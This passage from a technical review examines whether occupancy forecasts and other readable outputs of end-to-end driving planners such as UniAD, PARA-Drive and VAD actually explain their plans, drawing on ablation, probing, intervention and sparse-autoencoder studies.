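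A recording also shows only what happened on the path the vehicle took. Wang and colleagues made two forecasts at an intersection, one for the right turn the vehicle made and one for driving straight on. They could not score the second because no camera recorded the view along that path. Planners that produce a separate forecast for each candidate path, such as OccDriver, therefore make many forecasts that nobody can score against a recording.

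Other labels start from boxes that people have drawn around objects. In *Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self-Driving*, Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2023) count a point as occupied if it lies inside a vehicle's box. If a van's box ends at its doors, a ramp extending beyond them counts as free space, and a forecast that correctly marks the ramp as occupied loses points. A pallet lying in the road has no vehicle box, so it also counts as free space. Where a vehicle's labels had gaps, the researchers filled them by assuming a constant turning rate and acceleration, so some labels are themselves estimates.

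### Learning from later lidar sweeps

Forecasting models can learn from lidar without box labels. If a beam returns from 20 metres away, the space it crossed was free and something solid stood at the end. Later sweeps in a recording can therefore serve as labels for a forecast.

Khurana, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting*, trained a network to forecast a BEV grid from two seconds of lidar. They traced rays through the grid from the ego vehicle's later lidar positions and adjusted the network until the traced rays matched the recorded ones. They also scored the forecasts along the rays, since nobody had observed the full occupancy. Over three seconds on nuScenes, the forecast distances were off by 24% on average, compared with 30% for an earlier method that forecast the visible free space directly. Increasing the training samples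 from 8,000 to 94,000 improved the grid for the present, which then covered 59% of the area of labelled objects, up from 51%. Some forecasts still spread out and blurred with time.

In *UnO*, Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2024) labelled points between the lidar sensor and each return as free, labelled the 10 centimetres behind the return as occupied, and ignored everything else. The model trained on these labels can estimate occupancy at any point in space up to three seconds ahead. When the researchers used it to predict the distances of later lidar returns on nuScenes, the average error was 1.15 metres, compared with 1.71 metres for the best earlier method.

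The researchers then tested how much of each labelled object UnO marked as occupied, with its threshold set so that 70% of the points it marked were correct. Versions of the model found about 66% of the labelled object space. UnO found more than the same network trained only on human-drawn boxes, and it did well on small and rare objects. The researchers suggest that a network trained on boxes has to learn which objects belong to the labelled classes, and may treat unfamiliar ones as background.

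This addresses the pallet problem, because any object that reflects the beam is labeled as occupied. It does not help with the child behind the van, because training and scoring both ignore space that no beam reached. Some dark or poorly reflecting surfaces also return no beam. Occupancy learned this way has no classes, so an overseer can see that something will be there but not whether it is a cyclist or a post.

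### Calibration and invented objects

A planner that multiplies occupancy probabilities by a weight needs those probabilities to mean something. A forecast is calibrated if, among all the cells that it marks as 20% likely to be occupied, about a fifth turn out to be. To measure this, researchers sort cells into bins by their forecast probability and calculate

ECE = Σ (share of cells in the bin) · |average forecast − fraction occupied|

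where ECE stands for expected calibration error and the sum runs over the bins. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 cells.

| Forecast probability | Cells | Actually occupied | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 20% | 800 | 30% | 0.008 |
| 90% | 200 | 70% | 0.004 |

The total is 0.012, or 1.2%, which looks excellent because empty road dominates the average. Cells marked 20% were occupied about 30% of the time, and those marked 90% were occupied just over two thirds of the time.

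The 2023 study by Agro and colleagues contains one of the more detailed comparisons. It used lidar and covered only vehicles, up to five seconds ahead. On city recordings, three forecasters based on object lists had errors of 0.92 to 1.16, and three that produced grids had errors of 0.19 to 0.35. These figures appear to be percentages, since a fraction could not exceed 1. The object-based forecasters were overconfident because a few predicted paths cannot cover all the places a vehicle might go. These results favour grids for representing uncertainty, but as the example above shows, even an error of 0.19 does not guarantee good probabilities near a moving car.

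The researchers tested letting their own model draw on a more distant part of the scene for each point. The model then ranked occupied cells above free ones slightly more accurately, but its calibration worsened, with the error rising from 0.13 to 0.19.

Training choices can also distort the probabilities. For each example, UnO's training samples 900,000 occupied points and 900,000 free ones, although far more of the space along a beam is free. If one point in 100 is occupied, equal sampling multiplies the odds of occupancy by 99, so a point with a 1% chance gets an output of 50%. This is consistent with a test that treated the first point on a ray with an output above a cutoff as solid. The average distance error was 3.80 metres with a cutoff of 0.5 and 2.67 metres with a cutoff of 0.9. Equal sampling made later vehicle forecasts much more accurate, but an overseer should not read UnO's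 raw outputs as frequencies. PersistWorld's training also gives free cells four times the weight of occupied ones, and Wang and colleagues do not report its calibration.

Engineers can correct distorted probabilities after training by comparing them with recorded outcomes. *ReliOcc* (2024) supports this kind of correction for present occupancy, but reports that little research has examined how reliable occupancy predictions are. The evidence is still limited, especially for pedestrians and recent camera models.

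There is even less evidence about invented objects. IoU counts false positives and false negatives together, so a model that invents cars can score the same as one that misses them. In an automatic monitor, however, invented cars can cause false alarms, while missed cars can prevent real ones. Zheng and colleagues draw error maps that show invented cells separately, but their main scores combine both errors. Agro and colleagues (2023) show one forecaster inventing occupancy in two of four scenes and trace this to the object detector that supplied its input. In one of Wang and colleagues' scenes, PersistWorld placed stretched vehicles along a side street that no camera had yet captured. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often models invent objects.

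### When a road user may turn or go straight

Suppose an oncoming car is equally likely to turn across the ego vehicle's path or go straight on. If a model can predict only one path and is trained to minimise its average distance from the true one, it does best by predicting a path halfway between the two, which the car will almost certainly not take. UniAD avoids this by predicting six paths for each road user, and an occupancy grid avoids it by giving each of the two possible positions a probability of 0.5.

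Common scores can still reward the wrong forecast. Soft-IoU is a version of IoU for probabilities, which Agro and colleagues give as

Soft-IoU = Σ o·p / Σ (o + p − o·p)

where o is 1 for an occupied cell and 0 for a free one, and p is the forecast probability. Whichever way the car goes, the grid with 0.5 in both places scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A model that always bets on the turn scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5 if each scene counts separately. The honest forecast loses. Agro and colleagues saw a related effect in their results, where the overconfident object-based forecasters had high Soft-IoU scores because 64% of the road users in the test stayed still.

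A display can also hide the alternatives. If the car is equally likely to be in any of four places three seconds from now, each place gets a probability of 0.25, and a display that shows only cells above 0.5 shows an empty road.

Separate probabilities for each cell also don't show which cells will be occupied together. For example, two cells on the ego vehicle's path might each have a probability of 0.5. If an oncoming car will enter exactly one of them, the path is certain to be blocked. If two road users might each enter a different cell independently, the chance that at least one cell is occupied is 0.75. If a single long truck will cover both cells or neither, that chance is 0.5. The grid is the same in all three cases, so a planner that takes the highest probability under the vehicle's outline uses 0.5 in each.

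MP3 treats the flows into a cell as independent when combining them, which is wrong when they are alternative movements of the same car. Motion predictions keep each road user's alternatives separate, but unless the model predicts a cyclist and an oncoming car jointly, its predictions don't show whether the cyclist will swing out in the same future in which the car turns.

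## What happens to the plan when intermediate outputs are removed

An occupancy forecast can be accurate and still have no effect on the path the vehicle drives. One way to test for an effect is to remove the forecast and see whether the planner does worse. Researchers have run many of these experiments, called ablations, mostly to find out which parts of a model are worth keeping.

If the planner gets worse, there are two possible reasons. Learning to forecast occupancy may have helped the network form better internal features that the planner uses, or the planner may use the forecast itself while driving. An overseer mainly needs evidence of the second, because a training benefit doesn't show that the displayed grid influenced any particular plan. Many ablations can't separate the two because they remove a task from training and its output from the finished model at the same time.

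### How information reaches UniAD's planner

UniAD passes information between its modules mainly as queries, which are vectors of 256 numbers. Each query holds information from the BEV features about one thing, such as a road user or a lane divider. On the street with the delivery van, one query would represent the van and another the cyclist. The tracking module decodes a box from each query for the display, but it passes on the query itself. The mapping module does the same with 300 queries for lanes, dividers and crossings.

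The motion module takes both sets of queries. In each of its three layers, a road user's query exchanges information with the other road users, the map, and the BEV features around the road user's predicted destination. The ego vehicle has its own query, which goes through the same layers and so picks up information about the surrounding traffic. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, the final version of the UniAD paper by Hu, Yang and colleagues, describes the path decoded from this query at this stage as a coarse plan. The occupancy module combines the BEV features with the features of the tracked road users, one time step at a time.

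UniAD's planner takes the ego query, adds the navigation command, uses the BEV features again and outputs a path. It doesn't receive the boxes, the predicted paths or the drawn map, and the occupancy grid can change the path only in the correction step that follows. Removing motion prediction removes a display and a training task, but also the layers in which the ego query gathers information about traffic.

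### UniAD with and without its other tasks

Hu and colleagues trained several versions of UniAD on nuScenes and compared their plans in open-loop tests.

| Version | Average distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| With tracking, mapping and motion prediction | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| With occupancy forecasting as well | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All tasks, in separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

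They conclude that safe planning requires both motion prediction and occupancy forecasting. The table only partly supports this, because it has no version with occupancy forecasting but without motion prediction, and occupancy forecasting alone might have done just as well. The second row also adds three tasks at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from motion prediction.

Adding occupancy reduced collisions and barely changed the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Some of that reduction probably came from the correction step, which needs the occupancy grid and reduced collisions when Hu and colleagues tested it separately. That test is the best sign in these experiments that a readable output affected the path during driving. The rest of the reduction could be a training benefit.

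The collision counts are small. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a difference of 0.05 percentage points is only two or three samples out of 4,819. By the same calculation, the drop after adding occupancy is about 14 samples.

The version with separate branches learned every task, but its modules passed nothing to the planner. This version did worse than the one trained on planning alone, which suggests that the connections between modules matter more than the shared training. Later experiments by a group at NVIDIA suggest the opposite.

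### PARA-Drive: a display that engineers can switch off

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, started from UniAD and tested the links between its modules one by one. They first corrected the usual collision test, which ignored the direction the ego vehicle was facing and used half-metre cells. As a result, it had registered collisions on 0.38% of the human drivers' own paths, although none of those drivers had hit anything. Turning the vehicle's outline to its true angle and using finer cells reduced this to zero and cut UniAD's measured collision rate from 0.20% to 0.08%. Adding pedestrians, which the old test had left out, then raised UniAD's rate to 0.40%. The collision rates in the UniAD table come from the older kind of scoring, so they may include false collisions and miss real ones.

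With the new scoring, removing links often improved the plan. When Weng and colleagues removed the link from the map to motion prediction and the correction step, the collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.13%, and the average distance from the human path fell from 0.83 to 0.53 metres. Starting from that improved version, removing the link from motion prediction to occupancy made almost no difference, and removing the link from motion prediction to the planner raised the collision rate only to 0.20%. They attribute this to the BEV features, which they say already give the planner most of the information these links supply.

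They then blocked the BEV features and gave the planner information from a single module, as either its readable output or its internal queries. The table shows the collision rates.

| Module supplying the planner | Readable output | Internal queries |
|---|---|---|
| Motion prediction | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Map | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Occupancy | 1.85% | 0.38% |

A planner given only the driving command had a collision rate of 5.88%. Using the readable outputs made the rate much lower, using the queries made it lower still, and the motion queries nearly matched the full version's 0.13%. An auditor who looked only at the boxes would have missed much of what made those plans good. The map result is odd, because a map shows no vehicles. Perhaps the map queries contain information about traffic or speed that the drawn map leaves out. Or nuScenes may require so little reaction to traffic that detailed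 knowledge of the road is nearly enough.

In another set of experiments, the planner received only BEV features, without the outputs or queries of any other module. When trained with all the tasks, it had a collision rate of 0.20% and left the road in 0.32% of cases. Leaving occupancy out of training raised these rates to 0.64% and 4.19%. Since the planner never received the occupancy grid, the benefit of occupancy must have come through training. Leaving out motion prediction had a similar effect. Without mapping, collisions did not increase, but the planner strayed from the correct lane in 3.03% of cases instead of 1.20%. The two forecasting tasks also partly substituted for each other. When Weng and colleagues left out occupancy but gave the planner the motion queries, the collision rate was 0.14%.

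UniAD's version with separate branches had shown no such benefit. It was also worse at forecasting occupancy near the vehicle, with an IoU of 55.9 compared with 62.3 for the connected version. Its shared features may have been poor.

In the final PARA-Drive design, the map, motion and occupancy modules run in parallel with the planner. After training, engineers can switch them off, or run them less often for safety checks or a passenger display, without changing the planned path. With them off, the system runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.17%, and its planned path was on average 0.56 metres from the human path. With an image network the same size as UniAD's, its occupancy output near the vehicle was slightly more accurate (63.6 compared with 62.3 for UniAD).

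Weng and colleagues say the design does not compromise interpretability, which is fair if they mean that a person can still get a readable picture of the scene. But an overseer cannot change PARA-Drive's plan by editing its occupancy grid, however accurate the grid is. A planner like P3 can't plan without its forecast, because the forecast supplies part of each path's cost.

### Removing modules when the plan is driven

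PARA-Drive's tests were all open-loop, which its designers list as a limitation. In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) removed modules from UniAD and VAD in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive. Their simulator accounts for computing time by repeating the last steering, throttle and brake commands until the model has finished. UniAD produced 2.31 plans a second, so at 10 metres per second the ego vehicle would travel more than four metres between plans.

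Removing UniAD's occupancy module raised its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, by 17%. Ji and colleagues trace the improvement to the correction step, which runs only when the forecast shows a possible collision and takes more than 150 milliseconds each time. UniAD therefore reacted most slowly when something was in its way. This delay depends on the computer used, so the forecast might have been worth keeping on faster hardware.

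Every version of UniAD without motion prediction scored much lower. Removing the map module raised the score slightly but also increased collisions, 55% of which were with fixed structures. Most of VAD's scores fell by more than 33% when it lost either its map or its motion module.

Ji and colleagues argue that open-loop tests don't capture the value of predicting how others will react, which may be why motion prediction looked less important in PARA-Drive's tests. But removing the motion module takes away its internal queries as well as the paths it displays, so the experiment shows that the planner needed something from the module without showing that it needed the displayed paths.

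*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* presents BevAD, a planner that builds on PARA-Drive but trains on only one task besides planning, object detection. The researchers dropped the other tasks because initial tests showed no demonstrable gain in closed-loop driving and the extra modules slowed the system. BevAD succeeded on 72.7% of Bench2Drive's routes, compared with 16.4% for UniAD. Much of that gap must come from other changes, including different training data and a new type of planner. The gap was smaller on NAVSIM's real recordings, where BevAD scored 86.6, PARA-Drive 84.0 and UniAD 83.4.

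So a planner can drive well without learning to forecast occupancy. This seems to conflict with the large training benefit that Weng and colleagues measured. A stronger image network and more driving data may have given BevAD the useful features that PARA-Drive got from its extra tasks, but the published comparisons don't show whether they did.

The same study includes a cleaner test of what a planner uses while driving. The researchers blocked a trained planner's access to the outer 20% of the BEV grid on each side, without retraining it. The driving score rose from 66.9 to 71.8, so the planner had been using those areas and driving worse because of them. An overseer could not have learned this from an accurate map of the side streets. An attention map would not have been a safe guide either. In one scene, the planner's attention was strongly focused on a traffic light, but the vehicle still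 ran the red light.

### OccVLA: occupancy as a lesson

*OccVLA* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses occupancy to teach a vision-language-action model about three-dimensional space. During training, occupancy queries draw on image features inside the language model to predict the current occupancy grid, and errors in that grid help adjust the image features. Information flows from the images to the grid but not from the grid to the model's written reasoning or path, so engineers can skip the grid when the vehicle drives without degrading the plan.

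The researchers also let the text part of the model draw on the occupancy features. After training, they found no significant difference in text quality.

OccVLA first chooses a manoeuvre in words, such as slowing down and changing lanes to the left. A small network then uses that choice, the image features, and the vehicle's speed and past path to produce positions. Occupancy training raised speed-choice accuracy from 53.8% to 54.8%, direction-choice accuracy from 77.2% to 78.0%, and overall accuracy from 41.5% to 43.1%. This is a small training benefit, and because of the model's design, it is not evidence that the grid explains the plan. The grid had an mIoU of only about 10%. OccVLA presents it as an interpretable output, but someone who found a van missing from it would not know whether the van was also missing from the features behind the plan.

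### Planners with no view of the road

Zhai and colleagues built AD-MLP, a small planning network that uses no camera images. Its only input is 21 numbers describing the vehicle's recent path, speed, acceleration and driving command. Its plans were on average 0.29 metres from the path the human driver took, with a collision rate of 0.19%. The published figures for UniAD were 1.03 metres and 0.31%.

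Some of AD-MLP's lead came from differences in scoring. Weng and colleagues found that researchers had measured UniAD's error at one, two and three seconds, while the figures for AD-MLP and VAD also included earlier, easier moments in the average. When all three were scored the same way, AD-MLP, which uses no cameras, still came first at 0.56 metres from the human path, followed by VAD at 0.78 and UniAD at 0.83.

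The driving command gives the network a hint about the path it has to predict, because Zhai and colleagues set it to "turn left" when the recorded vehicle ended up more than two metres to the left within three seconds.

Li and colleagues removed the past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, is the one whose path error was within centimetres of VAD's. It had the same collision rate, 0.37%, as a version of UniAD whose planner also received the vehicle's own motion, and its paths were closer to the human ones (0.35 metres away, compared with 0.46 for UniAD).

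If a network without cameras can reach a given planning score, that score is no evidence that another planner used its cameras, let alone its occupancy forecast. The displayed outputs can also get much worse without the planning score reflecting it, as happened when Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images. When they added simulated rain instead, VAD's map score fell from 47.0 to 13.0, but its collision rate fell slightly and its average distance from the human path grew by only eight centimetres.

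Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern inside their own simple planner, which learned only from human paths. Its BEV features were most active in the area ahead when the planner had no information about the vehicle's speed, but mainly around the vehicle, and often behind it, when it did. They suspect that the network had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

The results differ in harder scenes. Weng and colleagues selected 686 moments when the command was to turn instead of to keep forward. In these scenes, AD-MLP had a collision rate of 0.94%, against 0.15% for UniAD and 0.14% for PARA-Drive. Ego-MLP also hit the road's edge more often than UniAD, in 2.93% of cases against 1.59%. They conclude that open-loop tests are still informative if researchers choose the scenes well and check whether the path stays on the road.

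Including easy scenes in an average can also obscure the benefits of training on an extra task. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to their simple planner, the average collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but the rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

These harder tests show that camera input matters for planning, but not that displayed outputs do. PARA-Drive did as well as UniAD in the turning scenes, even though its planner doesn't use the outputs it displays.

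### When the plan bypasses the display

A planner that bypasses the display can still have the information it needs. PARA-Drive's planner and occupancy module use the same BEV features. If those features represent the delivery van well, the module can draw it and the planner can steer around it. Planning directly from the features can even be safer, as in Hu and colleagues' example of the stationary car that the tracker missed.

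The overseer loses the link between the display and the reason for the plan. Suppose the vehicle hits the van, and the occupancy grid from that moment shows the van in the right place. With P3, an investigator could recompute the costs and might find that the weight on occupancy was too low. With PARA-Drive, the correct grid shows only that the features contained enough information for the occupancy module to find the van. The planner may have extracted different information from them.

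Repairs have the same problem. If the grid keeps leaving out the van's lowered ramp, an engineer could retrain the occupancy module until the ramp appears. Unless the training also changed the features the module shares with the planner, the vehicle would follow the same path as before, even though the display would look more reassuring.

An automatic monitor could still compare each plan with the grid and flag conflicts. But if the shared features miss the van altogether, the grid and the plan will probably both treat the space as free, so the monitor will find no conflict. A grid computed from a separate sensor would be a stronger check.

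The manufacturer may also switch the occupancy module off to save computing time, which leaves no grid to examine. An investigator then has to run the module on the saved camera images, with the same software and the features the system had kept from the previous frame.

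## Changing a prediction to see whether the plan follows

Removing an occupancy module shows how much worse a planner drives on average without it, but an investigator usually needs to explain a single plan. Suppose the ego vehicle slows behind the cyclist, and the display shows a prediction that the cyclist will swing out around the van. To test whether that prediction caused the slowing, an engineer could change only the cyclist's predicted path, run the rest of the trained network again and compare the two plans. Researchers call this an intervention. It needs no retraining, so differences in training can't explain a change in the plan.

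With P3, the engineer can edit the grid and recalculate the costs. In most end-to-end planners, the plan is computed from internal activations, so the engineer first has to find the prediction among them, then change it without affecting anything else.

### Causal confusion

A planner that learns from recorded driving can learn to rely on things that accompany human actions but don't cause them, an error usually called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a model whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model drives badly. An identical model with the dashboard covered drives well.

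Suppose the human driver brakes in 10% of recorded moments. Among the moments when the light is on, the driver is braking in all of them. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would be braking in only 10% of the moments when it was on. In the notation of causal inference,

P(brake | light on) = 1, but P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.1

where "do" marks a value that someone has set from outside. Recordings supply only the first number.

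De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game. A model that received the car's past path predicted held-out human actions better than one that didn't. When the two models drove, the one with the past path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, though with wide variation between runs).

More recordings of the same kind don't help. *CIVIL* (2025) considers a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Because the two positions are correlated, infinitely many policies fit the demonstrations, including some that locate the cup by looking at the bowl. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving equivalent. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a planner may learn to slow at intersections. It would then slow at empty ones and react late to a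 braking car elsewhere.

Tang and colleagues try to train such shortcuts out of a small version of VAD. They group its queries into typical contexts, then subtract from each query the part that the context alone would predict. The open-loop collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. But the plan still depended heavily on the vehicle's own speed reading. Setting that reading to zero raised the average path error about ninefold, from 0.74 to 6.94 metres in the original model and from 0.54 to 4.80 metres in the modified one.

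### Reading a prediction with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a quantity from another model's activations. To build one, researchers run the driving model on many scenes, save its activations, and pair them with what happened next, such as where a nearby car was a second later. They then train a simple classifier to predict what happened next from the activations. If the classifier is accurate on new scenes, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple model can extract.

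If a probe can predict where a car will be in a second from the driving model's activations, that alone doesn't show that the model computed the forecast. The car's present position and speed are enough to make a good guess, so a probe trained on the raw inputs would also do fairly well. The useful measure is how much better the probe does with the activations than with those inputs. Even a large gain doesn't show that the plan uses the information.

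In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied probes to three kinds of driving policy (models that turn observations into actions). The first learned by copying recorded human actions (behaviour cloning), and the second learned by trial and reward in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The third was SMART, an existing model that learned from recordings to predict the paths of many vehicles at once. The researchers treated one of SMART's vehicles as the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbour as the other road user.

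The behaviour-cloning policy, the reinforcement-learning policy and SMART all learned from Waymo's motion recordings. The first two received the positions, sizes and speeds of other vehicles directly instead of camera images, so detection errors do not affect their results. Neither outputs a forecast, so the researchers could read their predictions only through probes. SMART outputs predicted paths, but the researchers probed its activations in the same way.

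The probes divided the area around the ego vehicle into an 8 by 8 grid, 100 metres across, and named the cell that a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. Each cell is 12.5 metres wide. Jeon and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

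F1 is averaged over the cells, so rarely occupied cells count as much as common ones. For the behaviour-cloning policy, the probe scored above 50% on the ego vehicle's own future position and below 10% on other vehicles. With the largest training set, the gain over raw inputs for other vehicles was 6.1 percentage points at one second and 1.6 at four. For the reinforcement-learning policy, the gain was 5.6 points at one second, but the raw inputs did slightly better at four. SMART's advantage lasted all four seconds.

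More training data made the activations more informative about vehicles that would soon be close to the ego vehicle. But among those vehicles, the policies represented the ones moving away about as readily as the ones approaching.

### Empty roads and late warnings

Jeon and colleagues then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 simulated scenes. With every other vehicle gone, the behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Performance fell less for policies trained on more data.

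The researchers conclude that the policies partly rely on the mere presence of traffic. They also note that the recordings contain few scenes with a lone vehicle, so the policies may have been driving in unfamiliar conditions. Either way, the plan depended on other vehicles for reasons unrelated to avoiding them. An overseer who saw a plan change after a vehicle disappeared could easily mistake the change for sensible use of a prediction.

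A further test looked at the seconds before a simulated crash. For each grid cell, the researchers compared the probability that the probe gave to another vehicle being there shortly before the collision, w, with its average over whole episodes, a:

change in signal = (w − a) / a

If the policy had anticipated the crash, the signal should have risen around the ego vehicle several seconds ahead. For the behaviour cloning policy, the signal was weak and scattered four, three and two seconds before the crash, and became concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second. At 10 metres per second, that leaves 10 metres, so the vehicle could stop for a parked van only by braking hard. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to use.

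These episodes all ended in collisions, so late signals are roughly what one would expect. Comparing them with dangerous moments in which the policies avoided a collision would show whether early signals account for the different outcomes. A monitor that relied on these readings would still have had very little warning of the crashes.

### Editing the prediction

For the intervention itself, Jeon and colleagues used the probe in reverse. Inside the network, 128 numbers represent each vehicle. The probe has a set of weights for each grid cell, and these weights point in the direction in which the 128 numbers change as that cell becomes a more likely answer. Adding them to the vehicle's numbers pushes the prediction towards the chosen cell:

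g′ = g + (α / |S|) · Σₛ wₛ

Here g is the vehicle's original set of numbers, wₛ contains the probe's weights for the chosen cell at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the push. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe at a later layer reads the ego vehicle's plan.

In some scenes, the experiment moved another vehicle's predicted future into or out of the ego vehicle's path to test whether the plan would adapt. In others, it replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to test whether the plan would recover. The experiment started with 100 scenes for each policy and excluded unsuitable ones, such as those with no other vehicle. The table shows the number of cases in which the decoded plan changed as intended.

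| Policy | All cases | New route | Speeding up | Slowing down | Recovery from a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 36 of 59 | 20 of 23 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37 of 58 | 12 of 21 | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 40 of 64 | 13 of 23 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 13 |

(SMART's separate columns add up to 41 of 63, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.)

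Changing what the network represented about another vehicle changed the ego plan in a little over 60% of cases. This is more direct evidence that the plan depends on the prediction than any removal experiment gives. In two of the failures, both SMART cases, the researchers corrected the other vehicle's prediction and the ego plan turned the wrong way. Those plans did depend on the prediction but did not respond to it sensibly.

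In all these cases, the change appeared in a plan read by a probe. Jeon and colleagues did not let the vehicle drive on after the edit, so we don't know how many of the changes would have altered how it drove. The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies choose one action at a time and don't output a path several seconds long, so their "plan" is the probe's estimate of where the vehicle will end up.

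The grid is also too coarse to show small changes. If the ego vehicle drops at once from 10 to 8 metres per second, after four seconds it is 8 metres behind where it would have been and may still be in the same cell. Some of the behaviour-cloning policy's apparent failures to speed up could be speed increases of about this size. The grid also can't show whether a car passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare or a metre and a half.

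The edit to the behaviour-cloning policy may also have altered more than the predicted position, because its direction came from a probe that read other vehicles' positions poorly. A good control is to push towards a random cell with the same strength. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples of this, in which the plan mostly stayed the same or became erratic, but they give no overall rate. Without one, it is hard to say how many of the 36, 37 and 40 changes came from the content of the new prediction.

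### Features that nobody labelled

A probe can find only what its builders chose to look for. Some researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set. People then work out what each feature responds to.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, ran this kind of test on a planner with one camera and no occupancy or bird's-eye-view output. They edited camera images, for example by turning a green light red, while keeping the vehicle's past motion and route the same. In one scene, the plan changed from driving on to a full stop. They noted which features the edit raised or lowered, then raised each feature directly and measured the effect on braking.

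If those features carried the red light's effect to the plan, the two measurements should agree. They had the same sign in 61% of cases, where chance would give about half, and the correlation was only 0.172. So the plan clearly responded to the light, but single features explained little of how. An engineer who edits one internal feature and sees no change in the plan can't conclude that the planner ignores the thing that the feature seems to represent. (The same kind of image edit also works on models that explain themselves in words: *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a model's explanation names and measures how far the path moves.)

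*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes what looks like real causal confusion in GTRS, a planner that gives each candidate path separate scores for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced one feature at a time with its average value and recorded how much each score changed. Replacing a feature that responds to a car close ahead changed the traffic-light score. Cars often bunch up at lights, so the planner had apparently learned to treat a close car as evidence about the light.

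Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three other features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner had scored 0.524 before they inserted the autoencoder. The vehicle stayed on the road more but made less progress. Traffic-light compliance was almost perfect before and after, so the gain did not come from fixing the confusion about lights.

### CADET: influence compared with physical relevance

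These methods show what changes a plan, but not whether the plan should have changed. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether each object could physically matter. It works on a trained planner that keeps a separate query for each object.

CADET first removes one object's query, runs the planner again and measures how far the plan moves:

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖

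Here f is the planner, Q is the full set of queries, and e is the ego vehicle's state. Dividing rᵢ by the largest value in the scene gives the object's influence, Iᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1.

The physical test uses the object's detected position, speed and class:

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ

The detector's confidence is cᵢ. The overlap between the object's expected movement and the strip of road ahead of the ego vehicle is πᵢ. Urgency, τᵢ, rises towards 1 as the time to a collision shrinks, and is 0 for objects that will never meet the ego vehicle. The weight ωᵢ is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The final score is

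PCRᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ)

where σᵢ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets how much that counts. If ρᵢ is at least 0.6, CADET sets the score to 0, which protects objects that plainly matter. It flags anything that scores above 0.5.

For example, ignoring the variation term, a postbox well off the road with an influence of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.05 would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so CADET would flag it. The cyclist ahead, with an influence of 1 and a ρ of 0.8, would be protected.

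Real recordings aren't labeled with what a planner wrongly relies on, so Guo and colleagues built 400 simple artificial scenes and wrote a mock planner for them. It braked for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. CADET's flags had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.89, for an F1 of 0.92. The next-best method, which flagged every influential object, had an F1 of 0.50. It found 92% of the shortcuts, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong, mostly because it flagged genuine hazards too. Flagging every physically irrelevant object gave an F1 of 0.31, since most of those objects didn't affect the mock planner.

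The benchmark suits the method because nearly all of the benchmark's shortcuts are roadside objects, which the physical test is designed to identify. CADET's F1 fell to 0.61 when the mock planner relied only weakly on its shortcuts.

### SparseDrive under the same audit

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a trained end-to-end planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes containing 4,016 object queries. Removing a physically relevant object changed the plan by an average of 4.6% of its size, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant object. Relevant objects had about 9.5 times the influence.

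In single frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant one. Some overlap is likely because this compares the largest of perhaps 40 or more values with an average. Still, the planner gave something beside the road the same weight as something in its way, which an average over all objects would not have shown.

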